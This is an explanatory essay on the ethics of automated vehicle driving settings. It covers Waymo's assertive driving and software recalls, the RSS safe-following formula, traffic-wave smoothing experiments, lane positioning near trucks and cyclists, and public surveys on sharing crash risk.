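These are anecdotes, and some of the cars may have made mistakes. Waymo told Bindley that its software is designed to respect the rules of the road. But the pedestrian suspected that somebody had made the programming more aggressive, and the company confirmed that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped on a street with a double yellow line. A human driver would cross the line to get past, and now a Waymo will too. The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a car should cross the line to pass a cyclist, but Waymo has made one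 decision about the truck for its whole fleet.

A commuter who loses patience with double-parked trucks changes only their own driving, but Waymo changed how a whole fleet treats other people at stop signs and crosswalks, and those people had no say. The company's reason is fair as far as it goes, since a car that hesitates in a busy street delays everyone behind it and tempts them to swerve around it. One regular passenger told Bindley that Waymos had become useful for trips downtown, where they used to get stuck. But assertive driving also helps the company expand. A pedestrian on the crosswalk gains little from either benefit and has a car starting to move close by.

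Waymo's published record shows no sign that the change made its cars much more dangerous. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Its figure was 92% after 170 million driverless miles and 95% by June 2026, after 271.3 million. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82% at both of those later points. Most of the 271.3 million miles came after July 2025, so if the assertive style had greatly increased injury crashes, the 82% figure would probably have fallen.

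The data could easily hide a smaller effect. The 95% reduction means that Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and three crashes are far too few to compare one driving style with another. Injury crashes are more common. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Waymo had counted 707 fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. By June the figure was 841, an increase of 134 over about 51 million miles. However, Waymo was also improving its software in other ways during those months. If assertiveness made the cars slightly riskier and better prediction made them slightly safer, the totals would show only the net result.

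The comparison with human drivers also has limits. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller advantage on a different measure, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate was 71% lower than for human drivers in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, before Waymo's cars became more assertive.

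The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that empty cars can also make the injury rate look better, because a crash involving an empty car has fewer people to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles are now driven without a passenger, so this qualification is substantial for its robotaxi fleet. But empty cars don't explain the whole record, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car has passengers.

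### The same mistake in thousands of cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to a single software release. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would set off again to get out of the way. Each part of the software had a sensible purpose, and the feature had not caused this problem before the August release.

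The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo assumed that all of them had the defect. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the defect but no collisions.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation based on one media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, and the agency concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened already. Because the cars share software, one incident is good evidence about all of them, whereas one human driver passing a stopped bus is poor evidence about what another driver will do.

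Waymo also corrected the fault quickly. Its engineers identified it in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Every affected car received the fix between 5 and 17 November. (A software recall like this one is a formal notice to the regulator, and no car has to visit a garage.) Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers in twelve days. The fix also reached cars that had not yet encountered a school bus, which prevented them from making the same error.

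But the incidents continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told the regulator of five more incidents in November, although Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. A year later the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

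Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software fix, but this doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or around 18 million miles at 2 million a week. Over the following year the fleet drove well over 100 million miles. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents per mile by 80%, more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. Working out the real rate would take a full count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March.

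Some of the later incidents may also have had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a human assistant, working remotely in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

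Waymo had a similar problem with closed freeway lanes in 2026. In June it recalled over 3,800 vehicles that might drive into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles, again over closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers lists three more incidents on 9 November, when three Waymos entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

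Nobody reported an injury or collision from these incidents. California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared on 23 November. The second recall that week concerned intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November, two weeks before announcing it.

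Sharing software makes errors cluster, but it doesn't necessarily make them more common. Imagine 4,000 cars and a fault with a 1% chance of getting into any given driving program. If each car had its own program, about 40 would have the fault, and the number would nearly always fall between 20 and 60. If all the cars share one program, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all 4,000 do. The average is 40 in both cases.

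Errors that cluster can be worse than the same number spread out. Workers in a construction zone may cope with one car that drives past the cones, but three make the job much harder. Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. An old man who crosses the road slowly will meet some impatient human drivers and some patient ones. If a fleet's software starts moving slightly too early for slow walkers, he will have the same trouble with every one of its cars, even if the fleet's average record is excellent.

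### Human habits add up too

Himmelreich's comparison of one human driver with a whole fleet is unfair to the fleet, because one automated vehicle also makes hardly any difference. People driving their own cars caused the 330 deaths calculated above. If the harm from tailgating adds up across a fleet run by software, it also adds up across 200 million human drivers. In the January case in Austin, only one of the six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus was a Waymo.

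The usual reply is that nobody sets human driving habits, such as how closely Americans follow each other. A driver can stop tailgating but cannot make everyone else stop. By contrast, people decided that Waymo's cars should drive more assertively, a committee chose when to send out the school bus fix, and a Safety Board decided on the recall. Others can ask these people for their reasons and expect them to act on a better argument.

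This reply is right about most habits but not all of them. Governments set speed limits, and Nilsson could estimate the effect of speed on fatal crashes because drivers slowed down or sped up when the limits changed. A city that narrows a street or raises a crosswalk also changes how thousands of people drive there without persuading any of them. Traffic engineers have therefore faced the problem of scale for a long time. An official who raises a limit by 5 mph can use the power formula to estimate how many more people will die, just as a robotaxi company could if it raised the speed of its fleet.

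Still, a government has looser control than the company does. Many drivers ignore the speed limit, and drivers still decide for themselves how much room to give a cyclist or how soon to move off after a pedestrian has passed. Rebuilding a street takes months and affects only that street, whereas the company can change all those details in every city where it operates with one software update, and reverse the change the following week. So a driving setting is much more like a speed limit than like one driver's habit, but it covers far more of what a driver does.

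Scale therefore supports Himmelreich's conclusion mainly because automation lets someone choose a driving habit for everyone. The effects of small decisions also add up to high stakes, but that is true for human drivers too, and Evans and Husak were right to complain that philosophers ignored them.

### How uniform are automated vehicles?

Himmelreich's claim that automated vehicles would be "uniform in style" holds only within a fleet, because different companies write different software. A fault in Waymo's predictions about school buses need not appear in another company's cars. Competition also reduces the share of driving that each company controls. A setting that added one death per 10 billion miles would cause about 330 deaths a year if it applied to all American driving. If ten companies split that driving equally and one of them chose the setting, it would cause about 33, which would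 still be a good reason to examine it.

Even one company's cars are not identical. Waymo releases its software gradually, so for a while some cars run the old version and some the new. It also operates two generations of its driving system. The school bus recall covered only the fifth generation, but the November recalls covered both the fifth and the sixth, so a newer system can share faults with the one before it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, for cars that might slow down but not stop at a flooded lane on a faster road.

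Competing companies' cars may also become more alike in how they drive, even though the companies develop their software separately. The companies have to obey the same traffic laws, may train their software on similar recordings of human drivers, and need paying passengers. Ludwick's reason for making Waymos more assertive applies to any robotaxi company in a crowded city. If one company's cars get passengers across town faster by leaving pedestrians a little less time, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. The companies could then end up with nearly the same setting, even though nobody chose it for all of them. That would make automated driving more like human driving, where habits spread without anyone deciding on them.

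Regulators could use the differences between fleets to find out which settings work best. But American companies only have to report their crashes, not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars. Without the mileage, nobody outside those companies can tell which drove more safely.

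## Following distance

A car's following distance is one of the simplest settings in its software, and it affects many people outside the car. The usual measure is the time gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's speed. A car travelling 60 metres behind a van at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has a time gap of two seconds.

A longer gap gives the car more room to stop if the van brakes hard. The car can also brake more gently, which gives an inattentive driver behind it more time to react. But fewer vehicles fit into a lane when they are further apart, so queues form sooner. Other drivers may also cut into the gap. The car then has to fall back to restore it, which slows everyone behind and opens a space for the next driver.

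### The smallest safe gap

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for how far a car must stay behind the one ahead to be sure of not hitting it. All three authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that puts the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical form.

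The formula assumes a particular worst case. The front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car happens to be accelerating, and goes on accelerating until it reacts. Then it brakes until it stops. To avoid a collision, the cars must start at least this far apart:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

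| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Smallest safe distance between the two cars, bumper to bumper | 79 m or 39 m |
| $v_r$ | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| $v_f$ | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| $\rho$ | Time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| $a$ | Hardest that the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| $b_r$ | Least braking that the rear car will then apply | 4 or 6 m/s² |
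| $b_f$ | Hardest that the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car covers 15.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is travelling at 31 m/s. The front car takes 56.25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 120 metres to stop, so the gap has to be about 79 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 80 metres, and a gap of about 39 metres is enough.

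If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour with the gentler braking and 2,450 with the harder braking.

The proof that the formula works is short. Because the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If there is some space between them at both moments, they never touch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to prove that a car obeying this part of RSS will not hit the car ahead. The guarantee fails, however, if the front car brakes harder than assumed or reverses.

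### Which numbers are choices?

In the worked example, the lane's capacity almost doubles because the rear car will brake harder if it has to, without any improvement in the cars, the sensors or the road. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at more than 8 m/s², so both 4 and 6 m/s² are physically possible. The choice depends on how hard the designers are willing to throw passengers forward in an emergency, and how much they are willing to demand of the driver behind.

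The front car's maximum braking rate is a physical fact, but the rear car's driver or software has to estimate it. For a family car, 8 m/s² is a reasonable guess, while some sports cars can manage almost 13 m/s². If the front car in the example were a sports car braking that hard, a car 39 metres behind braking at 6 m/s² would hit it at about 57 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 13 km/h.

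Designers could eliminate this risk by assuming that the front car can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what a human or robotic driver may assume about other people. The industry standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists kinds of assumptions that safety models should consider, including how hard other vehicles might brake, but does not set their values.

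The response time is partly physical too. Sensors, computers and brakes take varying amounts of time to work, so designers have to decide whether their figure should cover 99% of cases or 99.9999%. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 second in the example adds 21 metres to the shorter gap. The acceleration figure is easier to control, since designers can program the software not to accelerate when the car is close to another, which would save about 5 metres.

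The formula comes from the laws of motion, but people have to choose several of the numbers in it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### How much room do the rules require?

People learn much simpler rules. Goodall notes that most driving courses recommend 2 to 4 seconds, that the French rule amounts to 2 seconds, and that Audi let drivers set its adaptive cruise control to anything from 1 to 3.6 seconds. At 30 m/s, with 5-metre cars, these rules compare with the RSS example as follows:

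| Rule | Time gap | Distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second advice | 4.0 s | 120 m | 860 |
| RSS, braking at 4 m/s² | 2.6 s | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Two-second advice | 2.0 s | 60 m | 1,660 |
| RSS, braking at 6 m/s² | 1.3 s | 39 m | 2,450 |
| Audi's shortest setting | 1.0 s | 30 m | 3,090 |

Human drivers routinely ignore the advice to keep a two-second gap. A busy American freeway lane can carry about 2,400 cars an hour, which leaves an average of 1.5 seconds between one front bumper and the next. If everyone kept a two-second gap, the lane would lose roughly a third of its capacity. A company that programmed its cars to follow the advice would therefore make congestion worse, but if it copied human drivers instead, it would be writing a common form of bad driving into its software.

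*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets exact minimum gaps for automated lane keeping systems, which drive by themselves on motorways and similar roads but can ask a human to take over. A car must stay at least 1.0 second behind the vehicle ahead at 7 km/h, rising to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. For buses and lorries, the minimum rises from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds over the same speeds. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply, so the same system may need a different setting on each side of a border.

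At 60 km/h the regulation requires a car to stay 26.7 metres back. With the other values from the example, RSS would require the same distance if the car were prepared to brake at about 4.4 m/s². But the regulation does not derive its gaps this way. According to United Nations minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Korea said that traffic rules governed the time gaps, whereas the regulation took its reference deceleration values from another regulation.

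To comply, the system must keep the minimum gap and also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. After someone cuts in, the car must restore its gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly except in an emergency. Braking gently protects the drivers behind but leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead for a little longer.

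American law often requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see is clear. On a lenient reading, a driver following another car can assume that car will also need some distance to stop. On a strict reading, the driver must also be able to stop for a stationary object, such as debris, that becomes visible only after the car ahead has passed over it. Goodall cites estimates by Le Vine and colleagues that a lane of automated cars could carry 4,108 vehicles an hour on the lenient reading and 1,367 on the strict one.

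Both estimates assume that cars travel at 70 mph on a dry road, respond in 0.4 seconds and brake as hard as they can, with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision whenever emergency braking is needed. The RSS formula gives similar results if the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s², with about 4,490 cars an hour, or 1,345 if the software treats the car ahead as a stationary object.

In the same calculations, accepting a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision raised the lenient capacity to 4,426. Accepting a hundred times the risk therefore allowed only 8% more traffic, but the calculations drew on tests in which braking varied very little. On real roads, with worn tyres and heavy loads, extra safety would probably require more space between vehicles.

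Passengers' comfort affects capacity much more. If the following car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², capacity on the lenient reading drops to 1,893 cars an hour. If it never brakes harder than a high-speed train, so that its passengers can work or drink coffee as they would on the train, the lane carries only 132 cars an hour.

Following closely mostly benefits the people further back, who spend less time in queues. The passengers of the close-following car gain almost nothing and are the first to get hurt if it fails to stop, and its manufacturer may have to explain the setting in court. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to choose longer gaps than would be best for traffic as a whole. How much delay is worth a small reduction in risk, though, depends on how one values time and life.

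### A few cars can smooth out traffic

These capacity estimates assume steady flow, but dense traffic is often unsteady. When one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little more, and eventually someone further back has to stop. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road and can persist after its cause has gone. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, note that such waves increase fuel consumption and make roads less safe.

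An automated car can damp a stop-and-go wave by letting its following gap grow and shrink. When the car ahead speeds away, the automated car holds a steady speed and lets the gap open. When the car ahead slows, it closes the gap instead of braking. Over time it covers the same distance as the car ahead, but the drivers behind it see much less braking.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using a 260-metre single-lane circular track. They put 21 or 22 cars on it and asked the drivers to behave as they would in rush hour, closing any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared each time, although there were no junctions or lane changes to cause them. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

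In the most successful run, the controlled car aimed for 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). Compared with the period when the wave first appeared, the variation in speed across all the cars fell by 81% and fuel consumption by 43%. Hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre, and 14% more cars passed a given point each hour.

A difference of a few kilometres an hour in one car's target speed changed how the 20 people around it drove. When the researchers set the target to 6.5 m/s, the waves weakened, but slightly fewer cars got through than with no control. When they later raised it to 8 m/s, the target was faster than the traffic could go, and a wave came back.

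The other runs had weaker results. A trained human driver who aimed for a steady speed halved the variation and increased the flow by 10%. A different automatic controller, which estimated the right speed itself, reduced fuel consumption by 28% but also reduced the flow by 2.5%. All these figures come from the best interval in each run. Drivers on the track could not change lanes, so no one could cut into the gap that the controlled car opened.

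Real freeways are harder. In November 2022, a group of universities ran a five-day test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 specially equipped cars in ordinary traffic (Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes the project). The cars used several control programs. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the ones that learned by trial and error in simulation, using a reward function the designers had to shape.

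Hayat and colleagues analysed one car that used a hand-designed program. The program targeted a smoothed speed, and a safety module capped the car's speed using much the same stopping-distance reasoning as RSS. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles. Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than ahead of it. The effect was strongest within the first 200 to 400 metres, and speed oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres.

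This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a test track, but it comes from one car on one morning, and the traffic behind may have differed from the traffic ahead for other reasons. It also suggests roughly how many such cars a road would need. If vehicles in dense traffic are 20 metres apart from front to front, and 3% of those in each lane are smoothing cars, there is one about every 670 metres, roughly the distance over which the effect lasted. At 1%, they would be 2 kilometres apart, and most of the traffic between them would go back to stopping and starting.

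The savings for the whole road are less certain. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, and its results rely heavily on models of each vehicle's energy use. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, generated from camera data on the same road, to estimate how much smoothing could reduce emissions.

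Even so, the experiments show that longer gaps don't always reduce capacity, because a car that briefly leaves more room can help more traffic through. They also show that a fleet can influence how other people drive long before it is large enough to have a measurable effect on road deaths.

### Should a car make allowances for a tailgater?

RSS keeps a car from hitting the one ahead and leaves the driver behind responsible for not hitting it. But Goodall cites a study of Google's cars in which another driver had hit the automated car from behind in 7 of 12 crashes over 19 months. This rate may have been normal for the suburban streets where Google was testing. The sensors on the cars may also have distracted people, or the cars may not have slowed down as other drivers expected.

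Goodall asks whether an automated car could take the vehicle behind into account when braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a tailgater 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The tailgater takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car also brakes at 8 m/s², the tailgater hits it two seconds later, with a speed difference of about 43 km/h. If the automated car brakes at just under 5 m/s², the tailgater stops in time.

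When the automated car brakes gently, it needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. It can compensate by keeping an extra 15 metres from the vehicle ahead whenever somebody is following too closely. Then it can brake gently without putting anyone in front at greater risk.

There is reason to make allowances for a tailgater even though, as Goodall points out, the tailgater is to blame for the danger. The tailgater's passengers may have done nothing wrong, and neither have the people in the automated car, who would also be in the crash. Leaving more room also does little to reward tailgating, since it does not get the tailgater anywhere sooner. The extra 15 metres would slow traffic a little and encourage other drivers to cut in, but most people would probably consider these drawbacks minor compared with a 43 km/h collision.

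The objection is much stronger when there is no room to spare. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, a car that brakes gently to protect the tailgater may hit the pedestrian. This would shift the risk from the person who created it to someone who had no part in it. A sensible setting would use any spare distance to protect the tailgater, but brake fully when that is necessary to avoid hitting someone ahead.

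Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a related rule that would make the front car speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind. They left it out because it could conflict with the need to brake for a vehicle ahead. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. This reason is practical and does not show that there is no duty to the people behind the car. It also does not apply to gentle braking within a gap that is already longer than necessary, because the car can still meet every requirement about the vehicle in front.

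### Larger gaps behind heavier vehicles

A car could also vary its gap according to what it is following. Goodall suggests that, to improve safety, a designer might have a car keep further back from vehicles that do unusually severe damage to others in a crash, usually because they are heavy. A disproportionate share of the fleet's crashes might then be with smaller, cheaper cars. If most of their owners had low incomes, many people would see the setting as discriminatory, even though nobody intended it to be.

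Whether the owners of small cars would have grounds for complaint depends on how the setting affects them. Suppose that a fleet's cars run into the back of 100 heavy vehicles and 100 small cars a year, and that longer gaps behind heavy vehicles cut the crashes with them to 50. Small cars' share of the crashes rises from half to two-thirds, but the number of crashes with small cars is still 100. Undoing the change would hurt the people in the heavy vehicles and the fleet's own passengers without helping anybody else.

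However, if the company makes up for the lost road space by shortening the gaps behind small cars, it transfers risk to them, as a car does when it moves within its lane away from a truck and towards a small car. Risk could also shift to small cars by accident, because their drivers may cut into the longer gap behind a truck and end up close in front of the automated car. A company that looked only at the total number of crashes could miss this shift.

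A car can also need less distance when the vehicle ahead cannot brake as hard. In the RSS example, the gap would be only about 26 metres behind a vehicle that could brake no harder than 6.5 m/s², compared with 39 behind an ordinary car. Many loaded trucks brake less sharply than cars, so a setting meant purely to prevent collisions could have a car follow a truck more closely than it follows a hatchback.

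The reason for keeping further back from a truck is that a collision would be worse, mostly for the people in the automated car. In a collision with a small, light car, the people in the small car are likely to suffer more. A designer who cared only about the automated car's passengers would therefore leave the longest gaps behind heavy vehicles, while one who gave everyone's injuries equal weight would also leave plenty of room behind small cars. Goodall does not think variable gaps are wrong in themselves, but he thinks designers should be able to justify them ethically.

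## Position within the lane

An automated car's position in its lane also determines how much space it leaves for heavy and light vehicles beside it. A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide and a main-road lane about 3.5 metres, which leaves roughly 1.7 metres to spare, or 85 centimetres on each side if the car drives in the middle. With traffic on both sides, every centimetre the car moves away from one vehicle brings it a centimetre closer to the other.

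A car centred in its lane can be closer to the vehicle on one side than to the vehicle on the other. Suppose an automated car has a truck 2.55 metres wide on its left and a small car 1.7 metres wide on its right, and all three are centred in their lanes. The automated car is then about 1.3 metres from the truck and 1.75 metres from the small car. It would have to move about 20 centimetres towards the small car to be equally far from both.

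Human drivers make adjustments like this without noticing, and they wander by about 20 centimetres anyway. Software can hold its position much more precisely, so a fleet with a 20-centimetre bias would repeat it at nearly every truck it passed.

### Google's lane-positioning patent

*Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), by two engineers on Google's self-driving car project, describes how software could choose a car's position within its lane. The software estimates the size, type and speed of each nearby object and works out where the car will be alongside it. It then finds a suitable distance to keep from each object, for example from a table based on how people drive, and combines these distances into a path, giving some objects more weight than others.

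The patent gives reasons for several of these distances. Moving objects get more room than fixed ones because they may change course. Trucks get more than small cars because they tend to wobble. Motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians get more because a collision with them would have worse consequences. With a truck on one side and a small car on the other, the automated car moves off-centre towards the small car.

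When there is too little room to keep every distance, the car in the patent's examples must always keep its distance from a pedestrian but may come closer than planned to a guard rail or "another small vehicle". If a motorcycle and a small car both need room, it can favour the motorcycle. So people in small cars tend to get less room when space is short. The patent describes what Google might build, not how its cars have driven.

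Moving towards the small car transfers risk to the people in it. For design choices of this kind, Goodall recommends asking the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's general questions about risk, such as whether the people exposed to it benefit from it, have a say in it and know about it, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing them. Here the automated car's passengers get much of the benefit. The company that chooses the setting also gains, because it can advertise that its passengers are safer. The people in the small car have not consented to the setting and probably don't know it exists.

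But the lack of consent alone can't rule out the move, because if the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, its passengers and the truck driver bear a risk that they never agreed to either. The company needs a reason that the people in the small car could reasonably accept. Making the two gaps equal is a good one. The truck's wobble may justify moving a little further, since it makes a collision with the truck more likely even when the gaps are equal. It would be much harder to justify moving further still just because the automated car's own passengers would fare worse in a collision with a truck.

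### The statistical trolley

Over a billion passes, the choice of lane position affects who dies. It doesn't feel like choosing whom to harm, because hardly any single pass ends in a crash. But if a fleet drives slightly closer to cyclists, cyclists will make up a larger share of the people killed and car occupants a smaller share, even if no car ever faces a crash dilemma. In 2019 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan called this a statistical trolley problem.

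Suppose a fleet passes a cyclist a billion times a year while a car is coming the other way. The figures below are invented. They assume that the risk of hitting either the cyclist or the oncoming car halves when the gap to it grows by 20 centimetres and doubles when the gap shrinks by 20 centimetres.

| Position | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 20 | 10 | 30 |
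| 10 cm further from the cyclist | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 cm further from the cyclist | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Moving 20 centimetres leaves total deaths unchanged but swaps the numbers of cyclists and car occupants who die. Moving 10 centimetres results in the fewest total deaths, with six fewer cyclists dying but four more car occupants.

Unlike a car in a crash dilemma, the fleet has other options, such as slowing down before passing. This would reduce deaths in both groups but make trips longer. The company would also struggle to find the best position from its crash records, because chance alone would often change a yearly total of 30 deaths by five or more. It would have to rely on near misses and simulations.

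### Where people would put the car

In an online survey for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked members of the German public to position an automated car between two other vehicles. Participants could drag the car in a picture to any of 99 positions. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that a smaller gap made a collision more likely. Bars showed the probability of hitting each vehicle. The total probability was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards the sides.

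The survey used 29 situations. The neighbouring cars had between one and five occupants, and in some situations a cyclist replaced the car on the right. The yellow car was either empty or had the participant inside. Each person saw only one situation, with the car starting at a random position. Of the 4,104 people who began, 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and completed the survey.

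Someone who cared only about avoiding collisions would put the car in the middle of the lane. On average, participants put it there when each neighbouring car had one occupant. When the numbers differed, they put it closer to the car with fewer people. The shift was only about two positions for each step in the ratio of occupants, so going from one-to-one to five-to-one moved the car eight or nine positions, less than a fifth of the way from the middle to the edge.

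People moved the car less when the fuller vehicle was on the right, and in several of those situations the car's average position did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suggest this may come from a German driving habit. In a traffic jam, drivers in every lane except the far left move right to leave a corridor for emergency vehicles, so moving left may feel wrong.

Imagining themselves in the yellow car did not significantly change where participants put it. They were apparently willing to accept a slightly higher chance of dying to protect a larger number of strangers. To check whether people had understood this risk, the researchers invited some of them back. When asked where a collision was least likely for them as passengers, 51 people put the car at position 49.5 on average, almost exactly in the middle. Another 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 of them picked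 the one with the car in the middle. So misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result, although everyone in the follow-up had already passed the control questions.

The willingness to take a risk for others is surprising given a 2016 study of crash dilemmas by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but said they would rather buy cars that always protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, just as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if they had a fair chance of getting out alive.

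That may be true, but participants in the two studies answered different questions. In a dissertation also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) notes that participants in the 2016 study also approved of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves as the passenger, though less strongly. The selfish preference appeared when the researchers asked what people would buy. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, so their participants might still buy a more protective car. Participants also had no money at stake when they chose a position in the survey. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating it with real money, which participants would lose if their car crashed.

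Krügel's dissertation also collects philosophers' objections to basing the ethics of automated vehicles on surveys. Surveys record preferences without the arguments for them, the preferences may be prejudiced, and people may change their minds once they have ridden in one of these vehicles. These are good reasons not to copy an average answer into software, but the survey is useful evidence against assuming that passengers will accept only a car that puts them first.

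In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident against its probability rather than just minimising the probability. National averages hardly differed, and the conflict between what people approved of and what they wanted for themselves disappeared in all eight.

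This is far more agreement than researchers found in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected almost 40 million judgments about crash dilemmas. The experiment found a strong worldwide preference for saving more people over fewer, but groups of countries differed, for example, in how strongly they preferred to save the young over the old. Some of the extra agreement about everyday driving may come from leaving such subjects out. Similar national averages can also hide large differences between individuals, who would still have to share the road with cars that used a single setting.

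### An algorithm that shares out risk

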